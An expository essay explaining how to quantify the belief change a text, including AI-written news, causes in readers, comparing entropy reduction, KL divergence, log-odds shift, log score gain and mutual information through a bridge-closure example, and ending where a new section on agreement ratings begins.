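# Measuring in bits how much an AI-generated text changes its reader's beliefs

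## Beliefs, uncertainty and the bit

Researchers who study persuasion usually report how far a text moved its readers in points on a survey scale. They can also express this change in bits, a unit from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. One bit is how much a person learns from the result of a fair coin toss. To measure a text's effect in bits, a researcher needs to know how likely each reader thought a claim was before and after reading, and whether the text caused the change.

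The question is now practical because AI systems write a fair share of what people read. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detection program flagged 9.1% of 186,000 articles, published online by 1,500 American newspapers between June and September 2025, as partly or wholly AI-generated. Some AI-written articles aim to persuade. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that users in Iran had placed close to 100 such articles in at least 20 news outlets under seven false bylines. Many of the articles were about what war with Iran would cost Americans. Two of the outlets have a combined Facebook following of more than three million, according to Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026). That figure helps estimate how many people could have seen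 the articles, but it doesn't show whether the articles changed any reader's beliefs. Public reactions would also be poor evidence, because the same users asked ChatGPT for social media comments that would look like ordinary people responding to the coverage, according to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*.

Suppose an AI system writes a 300-word local news article saying that the Mill Street Bridge will close for repairs next year. A resident of the town puts the chance of a closure at 50% before reading the article and 80% after. Assume for now that the article caused this change in her belief, and that we want to measure how large the change was.

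### Credences and odds

In philosophy, a person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a thing will happen has a credence of 0.8 in it. A person's prior is their credence before they see new evidence, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. The resident's prior is 0.5 and her posterior is 0.8.

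A credence can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). A credence of 0.5 gives odds of 0.5/0.5, or 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.8 gives 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Odds of q to 1 correspond to a probability of q/(1 + q), so odds of 4 to 1 give 4/5, or 0.8.

Odds are handy because they make Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, very short. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, write it as

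posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

where the Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The resident went from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so her Bayes factor was 4. In effect she treated the article as something four times as likely to appear in a town whose bridge is about to close as in a town whose bridge is not. This describes her response. Whether the article deserved it depends on how often articles of that kind turn out to be right, and with an AI author she may have little idea.

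### The base-2 logarithm and the bit

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log₂ 1 = 0, log₂ 2 = 1, log₂ 4 = 2 and log₂ 8 = 3. Evidence against a claim multiplies the odds by a number below 1, which has a negative logarithm (log₂ ½ = −1). Every doubling of the odds counts as one bit, whatever the person believed at the start. On this scale the resident's odds rose from 0 to 2, a change of two bits.

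The bit comes from Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted a measure of information that grew in proportion to the number of devices storing it. A relay, a switch with two stable positions, can store one bit. Three relays have eight possible states between them, and log₂ 8 = 3, so they can store three bits. Shannon credited the word "bit", a contraction of "binary digit", to his colleague J. W. Tukey.

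Shannon also wanted to measure how uncertain someone is about an outcome when some outcomes are likelier than others. He asked three things of such a measure. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. With equally likely outcomes it should rise with their number. And if someone breaks one choice into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole should equal the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. He proved that, apart from the choice of unit, only one formula meets all three demands:

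H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and H is the entropy. A person who gives an outcome probability p learns log₂(1/p) bits when she finds out that it happened, so she learns more from an unlikely outcome than from a likely one. Entropy is the average of that quantity over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It is the number of bits she expects to learn from finding out which outcome happened.

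Before reading, the resident gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5. Learning either one would give her log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, so her entropy is 1 bit. After reading, she gives closure a probability of 0.8. Learning that the bridge is closing would now give her log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 bits, and learning that it is staying open would give her log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits. Her new entropy is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when a person's credence is 50%, and it is zero when they are certain either way. Entropy doesn't show which side a person favours, since credences of 20% and 80% both give 0.72 bits.

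Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, starts with a credence of 50% and updates it five times, each time on one bit of evidence. The table shows the credence and entropy at each step.

| Credence | Odds | log₂ of the odds | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 89% | 8 to 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 94% | 16 to 1 | 4 | 0.32 |
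| 97% | 32 to 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

So the article raised the base-2 logarithm of the resident's odds by 2 bits and cut her entropy by 0.28 bits. Both numbers are correct, and anyone reporting the change in bits has to choose among these and several other quantities.

### The bits in a text and the bits in a reader

Shannon developed his theory to design systems that had to carry any message a sender might pick, not to explain persuasion. For that purpose he judged meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and he measured information by how many messages the sender could have chosen from and how probable each was. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an essay explaining Shannon's work to a wider audience, gives the example of a sender who can transmit only the whole text of the King James Bible or the word "Yes", and is equally free to choose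 either. One bit is enough to identify the chosen message, even if it is the Bible.

Warren Weaver separated three problems. The technical problem is how accurately the symbols get across. The semantic problem is how precisely the symbols convey the sender's intended meaning. The effectiveness problem is how well the received meaning affects the receiver's conduct in the way the sender wanted. Shannon's mathematics initially applied only to the technical problem, but Weaver thought it would help with the other two. He imagined adding a "semantic receiver" to Shannon's diagram to fit the message to what a particular audience can take in, though he offered no equations for it.

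A change of belief falls somewhere between Weaver's second and third problems. The resident has understood the article and partly accepted it, but she has not yet done anything. The number of bits by which her beliefs changed does not predict whether she will act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour such as signing a petition. In one of its experiments, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with attitude change (0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match) but had no reliable relation to change in behaviour (−0.16).

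The number of bits by which a text changes a reader's beliefs is a separate measure from the number of bits needed to store the text. Predictable text takes fewer bits to store, because an efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a symbol of probability p. In an example from *Information Theory*, a section of the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, four symbols with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛ need an average of 1.75 bits each, compared with 2 for a code that ignores the probabilities. English is far more predictable than that. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) recounts how Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated from the number of guesses that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used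 a language model as the guesser on 925 Reddit stories and found a figure consistent with 1 bit per character.

At six characters per word, counting the space, the bridge article has 1,800 characters. Storing it takes about 1,800 bits at 1 bit per character, or roughly 1,100 to 2,300 bits on Shannon's bounds. Even this number depends on who is predicting the text and how much they have already seen. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that in many kinds of text a language model needs fewer bits per character as it gets more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters.

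The 1,800-bit article moved the resident's odds on a closure by 2 bits. The two numbers have no fixed relation. Padding the article with quotations and a history of the bridge would add hundreds of bits to the text and might leave her at 80%, while one line from an engineer she trusts might take her to 97%. The engineer who drew up the closure plan would learn nothing about the closure from the same article. A reference entry on LessWrong, a forum whose members write about reasoning, makes the same point with a simpler example. If somebody announces your age to you and a stranger, only the stranger learns anything. The entry reserves "bit" for the storage of data and calls the unit of information the shannon. Most writers use "bit" for both, which makes it easy to confuse the amount of data in a text with the amount a reader learns from it.

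### Five points at the middle and five points at the end

Most experiments on AI persuasion report neither kind of bit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Its closest equivalent to the bridge article is a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. A conversation with the model moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than the message did, so the message alone must have moved them about 7 points. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) summarises election studies in *Science* and *Nature*, which found that chatbots shifted Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

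Percentage points are easy to understand and fine for many purposes, but the same change in points can require different amounts of evidence, depending on where the reader starts. When a reader goes from 50% to 55%, her odds rise from 1:1 to about 1.22:1, which is 0.29 bits. A reader who goes from 94% to 99% also moves five points, but his odds rise from about 15.7:1 to 99:1, a factor of 6.3, or 2.66 bits. By Bayes' rule, he needed about nine times as much evidence, measured in bits. This is less surprising in terms of doubt, since the first reader lost a tenth of hers while the second lost five-sixths of his.

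Conversely, evidence of a fixed strength changes readers' beliefs by different numbers of percentage points, depending on where they start. An article worth one bit to every reader moves a reader at 50% up by 17 points and a reader at 94% up by 3. An experimenter measuring in points would call the article powerful if most of the recruited readers were undecided and weak if most were already convinced, even though both groups had responded to the evidence in the same way and moved by one bit.

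Bits measure how strongly a person responded to evidence, but they are a bad guide to how much the response matters. A commenter on Arbital's tutorial correctly objects that raising a probability from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁹⁹ matters far less than raising it from 1% to 10%, although the two steps are nearly equal in bits (about 3.3 and 3.5). A resident deciding whether to take a job across the river has good reason to care if her probability of the closure rises from 50% to 80%. A rise from 94% to 99% is larger in bits, but she would probably plan for the closure either way.

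### What a probability has to be

Measuring uncertainty in bits requires probabilities, so the claim must be one that could turn out true or false. An agreement rating is not a probability. If a person agrees at 80 out of 100 that the council ought to repair the bridge, the 80 is not the chance of any event. Entering 0.8 into the entropy formula would still return 0.72, but this would not be 0.72 bits of uncertainty about anything.

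The answers must also follow the rules of probability. If the resident gives 0.8 to a closure, she must give 0.2 to the bridge staying open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this requirement through betting. On a simple version of the link between belief and action, a person with a credence of 0.8 should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bridge closes. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a closure and 0.30 in no closure would pay $75 for one ticket and $30 for the opposite one, and would lose $5 whatever happened, because only one ticket would pay out $100. The link is loose, since a person who hates gambling may refuse a cheap ticket on something she firmly believes, but it at least gives the number a meaning beyond a position on a slider.

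Answers of complete certainty cause the most trouble. A credence of 100% means odds of infinity to 1, so a reader who starts at 50% and answers "100%" after reading 300 words about a bridge has moved by infinitely many bits on the log-odds scale. One such reader makes a group's average infinite. Answers just short of certainty are nearly as awkward. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is less than one percentage point, and many people would round it away, but it amounts to 3.3 bits, which is more than the article moved the resident's odds.

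## Choosing which quantity to compute

The article about the Mill Street Bridge raised the base-2 logarithm of the resident's odds by 2 bits and cut the entropy of her belief by 0.28 bits. Researchers use at least five quantities that could be called "bits of belief change". For the same reader and text, one can be fifty times as large as another or have the opposite sign. A claim that a text moved its readers by half a bit therefore means little unless the writer says which quantity she computed.

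Here, q is a reader's credence in a claim before reading the text, and p is her credence afterwards. The claim is either true or false, so her credence that it is false is 1 − q before reading and 1 − p afterwards. H(q) and H(p) are the entropies of the two beliefs.

### The five formulas

Entropy reduction is the reader's uncertainty before reading minus her uncertainty afterwards:

entropy reduction = H(q) − H(p)

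A researcher who wants to know how much more certain a text made its readers should compute the entropy of their beliefs before reading minus the entropy after. The difference is negative when the text leaves them less certain.

KL divergence is the size of the move from the prior to the posterior:

KL divergence = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The formula takes the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the reader's credence in each answer changed, then averages these logarithms using her new credences as weights. The result, in bits, is zero if her credences stayed the same and positive if they changed in any direction.

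Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed the KL divergence between prior and posterior as a formal definition of surprise, and researchers often call it Bayesian surprise. According to *Novelty or Surprise?*, they gave it a unit, the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the observer's belief in one hypothesis. Bayesian surprise differs from the improbability of the observation. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* recounts Itti and Baldi's example of a television showing random static. Every frame is very improbable, but once the viewer has realised that there is no signal, further frames don't change her beliefs.

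Writers on Bayesian surprise disagree about which belief comes first in the formula, and the order affects the result. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022), which compares 18 definitions, puts the prior first, so the old credences are the weights in the average. *Human Perception of Surprise* (Chhibber, Goh and colleagues, 2018) notes that Itti and Baldi allowed either order. For the resident's move from 50% to 80%, the formula above gives 0.28 bits and the reversed one gives 0.32. Here "KL divergence" always means the version weighted by the new credences.

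The log-odds shift is the change in the base-2 logarithm of the reader's odds:

log-odds shift = log₂(p/(1 − p)) − log₂(q/(1 − q))

It shows how hard the text pushed her, and its sign shows which way.

The log score gain depends on the facts as well as on the reader:

log score gain = log₂(p/q) if the claim is true, and log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it is false

It is positive when the reader moved towards the truth. Nobody can compute it until the truth is known.

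Mutual information is an average over many texts and readers, so it has no value for a single case. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂[P(x, y)/(P(x) P(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. X might be the text a person received and Y the answer she gave. If the texts made no difference to the answers, every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

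The table gives the other four measures for three readers. All figures are in bits.

| Credence before and after | Entropy reduction | KL divergence | Log-odds shift | Log score gain if the claim is true | Log score gain if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | +0.28 | 0.28 | +2.00 | +0.68 | −1.32 |
| 80% to 20% | 0 | 1.20 | −4.00 | −2.00 | +2.00 |
| 1% to 4% | −0.16 | 0.04 | +2.04 | +2.00 | −0.04 |

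### Why the numbers disagree

The reader who went from 80% to 20% was fairly sure that the bridge would close, and after reading a denial from the council she was equally sure that it wouldn't. Her entropy was 0.72 bits both times, so a study that reported only entropy reduction would record no effect, even though the text reversed her opinion.

Her KL divergence can be 1.2 bits because KL divergence has no upper limit, unlike the entropy of a yes-or-no question, which can't exceed 1 bit. *Ranking the Impact of Different Tests on a Hypothesis*, which uses KL divergence to rank tests by how much their results change belief in a hypothesis, gives an example that starts from a credence of 10%. A move to 20% gives 0.064 bits, and a move to 80% works out at 1.97. The paper treats a value above 1 as a sign that the evidence has reversed an earlier belief, which is a fair rule of thumb but not strictly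 true. A reader who goes from 1% to 50% scores 2.33 bits but has only become undecided.

The third reader began by giving a 1% chance to a claim, perhaps the rumour that the council secretly plans to demolish the bridge. The text raised her credence to 4%. Her odds rose from 1:99 to 1:24, a factor of about 4, which is about as large a change as the bridge article produced in the resident's odds. Yet she is now less certain than before, because 4% is closer to 50% than 1% is. Her KL divergence is tiny because it weights the change for each answer by her new credence in that answer. Her credence in the rumour quadrupled, which is worth 2 bits, but that term has a weight of only 0.04. The remaining 0.96 falls on the answer "no demolition", and her credence in that barely changed.

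For the first reader, entropy reduction and KL divergence agree to the last decimal. This is a coincidence of where she started. A little algebra gives the general relation for a yes-or-no claim:

KL divergence = entropy reduction + (q − p) × log₂(q/(1 − q))

When the prior is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so the second term is zero. For the reader who went from 80% to 20%, the term is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 bits, which is her entire KL divergence. For the reader of the rumour, it is −0.03 × −6.63 = 0.20 bits, which added to an entropy reduction of −0.16 bits gives a KL divergence of 0.04 bits. The second term is positive when a reader moves against her initial leaning and negative when she moves further in the direction she already leaned, so KL divergence is larger than entropy reduction for texts that contradict their readers and smaller for texts that confirm what they thought.

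KL divergence is also the average of the two log score gains in the table, weighted by the resident's new credences: 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits. It is therefore the improvement in accuracy that a reader would expect if she took her new beliefs at face value. This is why it is never negative, even for a reader who has just believed a lie. The log score gain depends instead on what actually happened. If the bridge closes, the resident gained 0.68 bits, and if it stays open, she lost 1.32. The loss is larger because her credence that the bridge would stay open fell by a factor of 2.5, from 0.5 to 0.2, while her credence that it would close rose by a factor of only 1.6.

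When the truth isn't known yet, a researcher can use the credence of someone better informed as the weight. *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief* defines information relative to a reference belief in this way, and associates a negative result with misinformation. If the engineer on the project puts the chance of closure at 60%, the resident's move scores 0.6 × 0.68 − 0.4 × 1.32 = −0.12 bits. Judged by the engineer's estimate, the article moved her belief in the right direction but too far.

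### Weight of evidence

The log-odds shift has a longer history than the bit. I. J. Good was the mathematician Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when both were breaking German codes. His paper *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Turing added up clues using this shift, which is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The philosopher Charles Peirce had already called that logarithm the weight of evidence in 1878. Turing worked in base 10 and named his unit the ban, after Banbury, the town where a printer made the codebreakers' scoring sheets. For everyday use he preferred the deciban, a tenth of a ban. One bit is 3.01 decibans.

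In *Weight of Evidence*, Good states the basic property that adding the weight of evidence to the initial log-odds gives the final log-odds. This is Bayes' rule after taking the logarithm of both sides. So if a reader follows Bayes' rule, the shift in her log-odds equals the weight of evidence she found in the text, whatever her prior.

Good also thought that a deciban, a Bayes factor of about 5/4 or a third of a bit, was roughly the smallest amount of evidence that a person could perceive. If he was right, a reader who goes from 50% to 55%, a shift of 0.29 bits, has responded to about the least evidence she could notice.

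He gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so each six gives 1 bit of evidence for loading. Any other number has a Bayes factor of 4/5, which is 0.32 bits against loading. Three sixes in ten throws therefore give 3 − 7 × 0.32 = 0.75 bits in favour of loading, regardless of their order or the observer's prior belief. If the die is fair, an average throw gives 0.10 bits against loading. Turing had noticed that, in general, the expected weight of evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative. This result assumes that the observer knows how likely each outcome is under each hypothesis, so a reader who overestimates a source's reliability can still collect any number of bits in favour of a false claim.

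Weights add up in this simple way only if the pieces of evidence are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. Throws of a die meet this condition, but news articles often don't. If two newspapers have rewritten the same council press release, the second article adds almost no evidence to the first. An AI system can produce fifty rewrites in minutes, and a resident who counted just two of them at 2 bits each would go from 50% to 94% because of one press release. She can still add the weights of dependent evidence if she counts only what the second article adds once she has read the first.

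Suppose instead that the resident reads two independent articles, each worth 1 bit. Her credence goes from 50% to 67% and then to 80%. The table shows how much credit each article gets under each measure.

| Measure | First article | Second article | Sum | Both read at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Entropy reduction | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

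The steps in KL divergence add up to only half of the whole here, but they can also add up to too much. If a correction later takes the resident from 80% back to 50%, the two steps total 0.28 + 0.32 = 0.60 bits even though she ended where she began, because KL divergence is never negative and the steps can't cancel. Only the log-odds shift gives two equally strong articles the same value. Entropy reductions do sum correctly, but they give the two articles very different values depending on which one she read first.

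Some evidence suggests that people's sense of how much a statement matters tracks the log-odds shift more closely than other measures. Warstadt, Agha and Franke (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, asked participants how likely the answer to a yes-or-no question was to be "yes", showed them a reply, asked again, and had them rate the reply's relevance. For example, if the question is whether a wedding will be outdoors, "It's cloudy" is a weak reply and "It already started to rain" is a strong one. A measure based on the Bayes factor predicted the ratings better than measures based on KL divergence or change in entropy. The measures ranked the same in a second experiment that didn't prompt participants to think about probabilities before rating relevance. Relevance ratings don't measure persuasion, so these results support the log-odds shift only as a description of how strong evidence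 feels.

The same experiments revealed a gap in all of these measures, because participants sometimes called a reply relevant although their own credence hadn't changed. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people can hold the same credence more or less firmly. In their example, someone who has seen two red apples and one green apple drawn from a barrel learns that the true proportion of red apples matches her estimate. She gives the same probability as before but is much surer of it. If the resident, already at 80%, read an engineer's report that also put the chance of closure at 80%, every formula in this section would return zero, though the next rumour might now affect her far less. To record such a change, a researcher also has to ask readers how committed they are to their answers.

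### Averages over the texts a reader might see

Entropy reduction and KL divergence can differ widely for a single text, but for a reader who follows Bayes' rule they have the same average over all the texts she might have received.

Suppose a neighbour believes the closure is 80% likely and is about to open the local newspaper, which will either confirm or deny it. She thinks the newspaper would confirm a real closure 95% of the time and would wrongly report one 20% of the time when there is none. Her beliefs imply an 80% chance that the article will confirm the closure.

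| Article | Her chance of seeing it | Her credence afterwards | Entropy reduction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the closure | 80% | 95% | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Denies the closure | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 80% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two measures differ by (q − p) times the prior log-odds, which are the same whichever article arrives. A reader who follows Bayes' rule can't expect an article to move her belief in a particular direction, because if she did, she should have moved it already. Her possible posteriors therefore average to her prior, as they do in the table, so q − p averages to zero and the two measures have the same average.

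The shared average, 0.35 bits, is the mutual information between what the paper prints and whether the bridge closes. Neuroscientists met the same problem in measuring how much a nerve cell's response reveals about a single stimulus. Bezzi, in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, points out that KL divergence, entropy reduction and any weighted mixture of the two all average to the mutual information, so the average can't be used to choose between them for a single case. Of these, only KL divergence is never negative and only entropy reduction is fully additive. Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, had already shown that no measure for single cases keeps all the convenient properties of mutual information, and considered the non-negative form the more useful.

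Bezzi uses a place cell, a neuron that fires when a rat is at one particular spot on a track, to show how entropy reduction can go wrong. That spot should count as the most informative on the track. But the cell's firing rate varies there, while everywhere else the cell is reliably silent, and if the variation is large enough, entropy reduction ranks the spot as the least informative. Entropy reduction similarly underrates texts that make a confident reader less certain.

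The equality of the averages is of limited help in experiments on persuasion because it holds over the texts a reader might have seen, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. An experimenter usually gives everybody the same persuasive text, and it usually pushes most of them the same way. If every reader goes from 1% to 4%, the average KL divergence is 0.04 bits and the average entropy reduction is −0.16 bits, and adding more readers won't make them equal. The averages can also differ when a writer would have argued for the closure whatever the facts were and his readers don't know this. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2018) used the equality to test rationality. If people's beliefs move more on average than their uncertainty falls, they can't all be following Bayes' rule.

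### What the information is worth to someone

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, the economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to some possible decision-maker.

Suppose a ferry company sells a season pass for $60. Without a pass, the resident would spend $100 on single tickets if the bridge closed and nothing if it stayed open, so she should buy the pass when she thinks the chance of closure is above 60%. If the article moves her from 50% to 80%, she buys a pass she would otherwise have skipped. By her new belief, the article is worth $20 to her, because she pays $60 instead of an expected $80 on single tickets. News that moves someone from 80% to 20% is worth $40, because she skips the $60 pass and expects to spend $20 on single tickets. News that moves someone from 1% to 4%, or from 94% to 99%, is worth nothing,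 because she does the same thing either way.

A measure based on this one decision would be useless for most purposes, but it is valid. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure is valid if and only if it has three properties. News that leaves beliefs unchanged must count as zero, no piece of news may count as negative, and the order in which a reader receives several pieces of news must not change the expected total. The first and third properties together mean that two articles must have the same expected total whether she reads them one after the other or both at once.

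KL divergence passes, and the decision behind it is a bet, which Frankel and Kamenica trace to a 1956 paper by Kelly. Suppose the resident bets all her savings on whether the bridge will close. She splits the money between a ticket for closure and a ticket against it in proportion to her credences, and the winning ticket pays twice its price. If her credence in closure is 50%, she ends up with what she started with either way. If it is 80%, she ends up with 1.6 times her savings if the bridge closes and 0.4 times if it doesn't. Counted in doublings, these outcomes are +0.68 and −1.32, which are her two log score gains. If each doubling is worth the same to her, the value of the article is the average of these two numbers, weighted by her new credences, or 0.28 bits.

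Every valid measure of information is paired with exactly one measure of uncertainty, so that the expected amount of information always equals the expected fall in uncertainty. KL divergence is paired with entropy. Variance is paired with a different measure, so if a researcher reports KL divergence alongside the variance of readers' beliefs, the expected KL divergence won't equal the expected fall in variance, even for perfectly rational readers.

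Entropy reduction fails as a measure of a single piece of news because it can be negative, although entropy is a good measure of uncertainty. The signed log-odds shift fails for the same reason. The absolute log-odds shift is never negative, but it is a distance metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and that passing through an intermediate belief never makes the total shorter. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no distance metric on beliefs is valid.

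The absolute shift can give the same evidence a higher score when it is read in parts. Suppose a reader at 50% sees two independent articles, each of which is right two times in three, so each moves her by 1 bit in one direction or the other. If she reads them separately, the absolute shifts always add up to 2 bits. If she reads them together, she moves by 2 bits when they agree, which happens five times in nine, and stays at 50% when they don't, so the average is 1.11 bits. With KL divergence, the expected total is 0.15 bits whether she reads them separately or together.

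KL divergence isn't the only valid measure, so the theorem isn't an argument for bits in particular. The squared difference in credence, (p − q)², is also valid, and its measure of uncertainty is p(1 − p), up to a constant factor. The choice between them depends on which decisions the researcher cares about. Frankel and Kamenica show that every valid measure for a yes-or-no claim amounts to a collection of decisions like the one about the ferry pass, each with its own threshold. The squared difference weights all thresholds equally. KL divergence weights a threshold r by 1/(r(1 − r)), so a decision with a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one with a threshold of 50%. This weighting suits claims about rare disasters, because people insure against small probabilities, but it is harder to defend for a claim about a bridge closure.

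### When the strength of evidence matters more

The theorem is a reason to stop reporting log-odds shifts only if researchers want to know what a text was worth to its readers. Frankel and Kamenica restrict their test to measures of the benefits of information, and say there is no reason to expect a measure of its cost to pass. A measure of the strength of evidence need not pass either. The bridge article may be worth $20 to one reader and nothing to another while giving both of them 2 bits of evidence. Someone comparing how well two AI systems persuade will often want the log-odds shift because it stays the same across readers, whereas decision value is designed to change with the reader's starting point.

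However, that stability holds only if readers at 1% and readers at 50% treat the same article as equally strong evidence, and they might not. A reader who thinks a rumour absurd may also distrust any source that repeats it, which would make her Bayes factor smaller. If the shifts in a study vary with the prior, their average describes only the people who took part and can't be applied to an audience with different views.

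The theorem does give a good reason to keep the sign. The signed shifts from successive texts add up to the overall shift, while the total of the absolute shifts depends on how the material is divided. The choice could also affect payment. Frankel and Kamenica consider a seller who is paid for information as he reveals it, and show that only a valid measure ensures that he never gains by holding some back. If a client paid an AI company by the absolute log-odds shift of each article, the company would have an incentive to publish in instalments.

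### Matching the measure to the purpose

The signed log-odds shift is the right quantity for measuring how strongly a text moves a reader's belief. It suits comparisons between texts and between readers who started with different beliefs. Near-certain answers distort this measure the most, so the researcher has to say how she treated answers of 0% and 100%.

For measuring how far beliefs moved, regardless of direction, KL divergence is better than the absolute log-odds shift. It has a clear meaning as expected value to a decision-maker, and it doesn't inflate the total when a text arrives in pieces. The report should state that the weights come from the posterior. It should also give a signed measure alongside KL divergence, which doesn't show which way beliefs moved.

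Entropy reduction is suited to studies of certainty, such as whether an AI-written explainer leaves people surer or more doubtful about a question. It is positive if they become surer and negative if they become more doubtful. A value of zero should be checked against the credences, since it may hide a reversal, such as a move from 80% to 20%. Only the log score gain measures accuracy, and it requires a claim whose truth somebody can establish. Mutual information describes a whole set of texts, for example how much the choice between them affects what readers go on to say, so it can't be used to rank individual readers.

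Whichever quantity a study reports, it should publish each reader's credences before and after reading, because the other quantities can't be calculated from group averages. Suppose an article takes half of its readers from 50% to 80% and the other half from 50% to 20%. The average credence is 50% both before and after, so all of the formulas give zero when applied to the averages, even though every reader moved by 2 bits in log-odds and 0.28 bits in KL divergence.

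## Asking readers how likely they think a claim is

The formulas in the previous section use a reader's credences, which a researcher has to get from a questionnaire. Seemingly minor choices, such as how many answers to list or how to treat a reply of 100%, can change the result by several bits.

### Turning the message into a claim

The bridge article's message is that the Mill Street Bridge will close for repairs next year. Two residents could both say this is 80% likely and mean different things, because one would count a single lane closed for a weekend and the other would count only a full closure. A claim with a definite answer would be "The council will close the Mill Street Bridge to all cars for at least seven days in a row next year." Residents could check the road and agree on whether this had happened, even if they disagreed about other things.

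Suppose the article also reported that most residents support the closure. A reader's belief about the share who support it is a probability distribution over every value from 0% to 100%. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, an online guide to measuring beliefs, the economist Healy recommends asking instead how likely it is that one randomly chosen resident supports the closure, which takes only one number to answer. But this question can't distinguish a reader who knows from a poll that exactly half of the town supports the closure from a reader who has no idea, because both will answer 50%.

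The researcher then lists the possible answers, which must cover every possibility without overlapping. The number of bits depends on this list. With two answers, "closes" and "stays open", the resident's move from 50% to 80% for "closes" cut her entropy by 0.28 bits. Suppose the researcher instead splits "closes" into "closes between January and June" and "closes between July and December". If the resident thought the two halves of the year equally likely and the article gave no date, her credences go from 25% to 40% for each half, and from 50% to 20% for "stays open". The last column of the table is for a different article, which mentions a spring start and leaves her at 70% for the first half of the year, 10% for the second and 20% for "stays open".

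| | Two answers | Three answers, no date in the article | Three answers, spring date in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Entropy after | 0.72 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Entropy reduction | +0.28 | −0.02 | +0.34 |
| KL divergence | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

When the article gave no date, splitting one answer turned a gain in certainty into a slight loss, although her beliefs are the same in both columns. By Shannon's rule for a choice made in two steps, her total uncertainty is her uncertainty about whether the bridge will close, plus the chance of a closure times her uncertainty about when. That was 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits before she read the article and 0.72 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.52 bits after. She became surer that the bridge will close, but this also gave more weight to her uncertainty about the date, which slightly raised the total.

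Splitting "closes" into two halves of the year left the KL divergence at 0.28 bits because the article multiplied her credence in both halves by the same factor. The split raises the KL divergence only when the text also changes how she divides her credence in the closure between the two halves, as the spring date did. Those extra 0.37 bits would not have been measured with the two-answer list. The log-odds shift is calculated for one particular answer. It is 2 bits for "closes" on either list, but only 1 bit for "closes between January and June", since the odds of that went from 1:3 to 2:3.

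A longer list of answers may also change what people reply. A reader with no idea might give each answer an equal share, which puts the chance of a closure at 50% if one of two answers is a closure, and at 67% if two of three are. For these reasons, the researcher should fix the list before collecting data and compare texts only on the same list.

### Probabilities and agreement ratings

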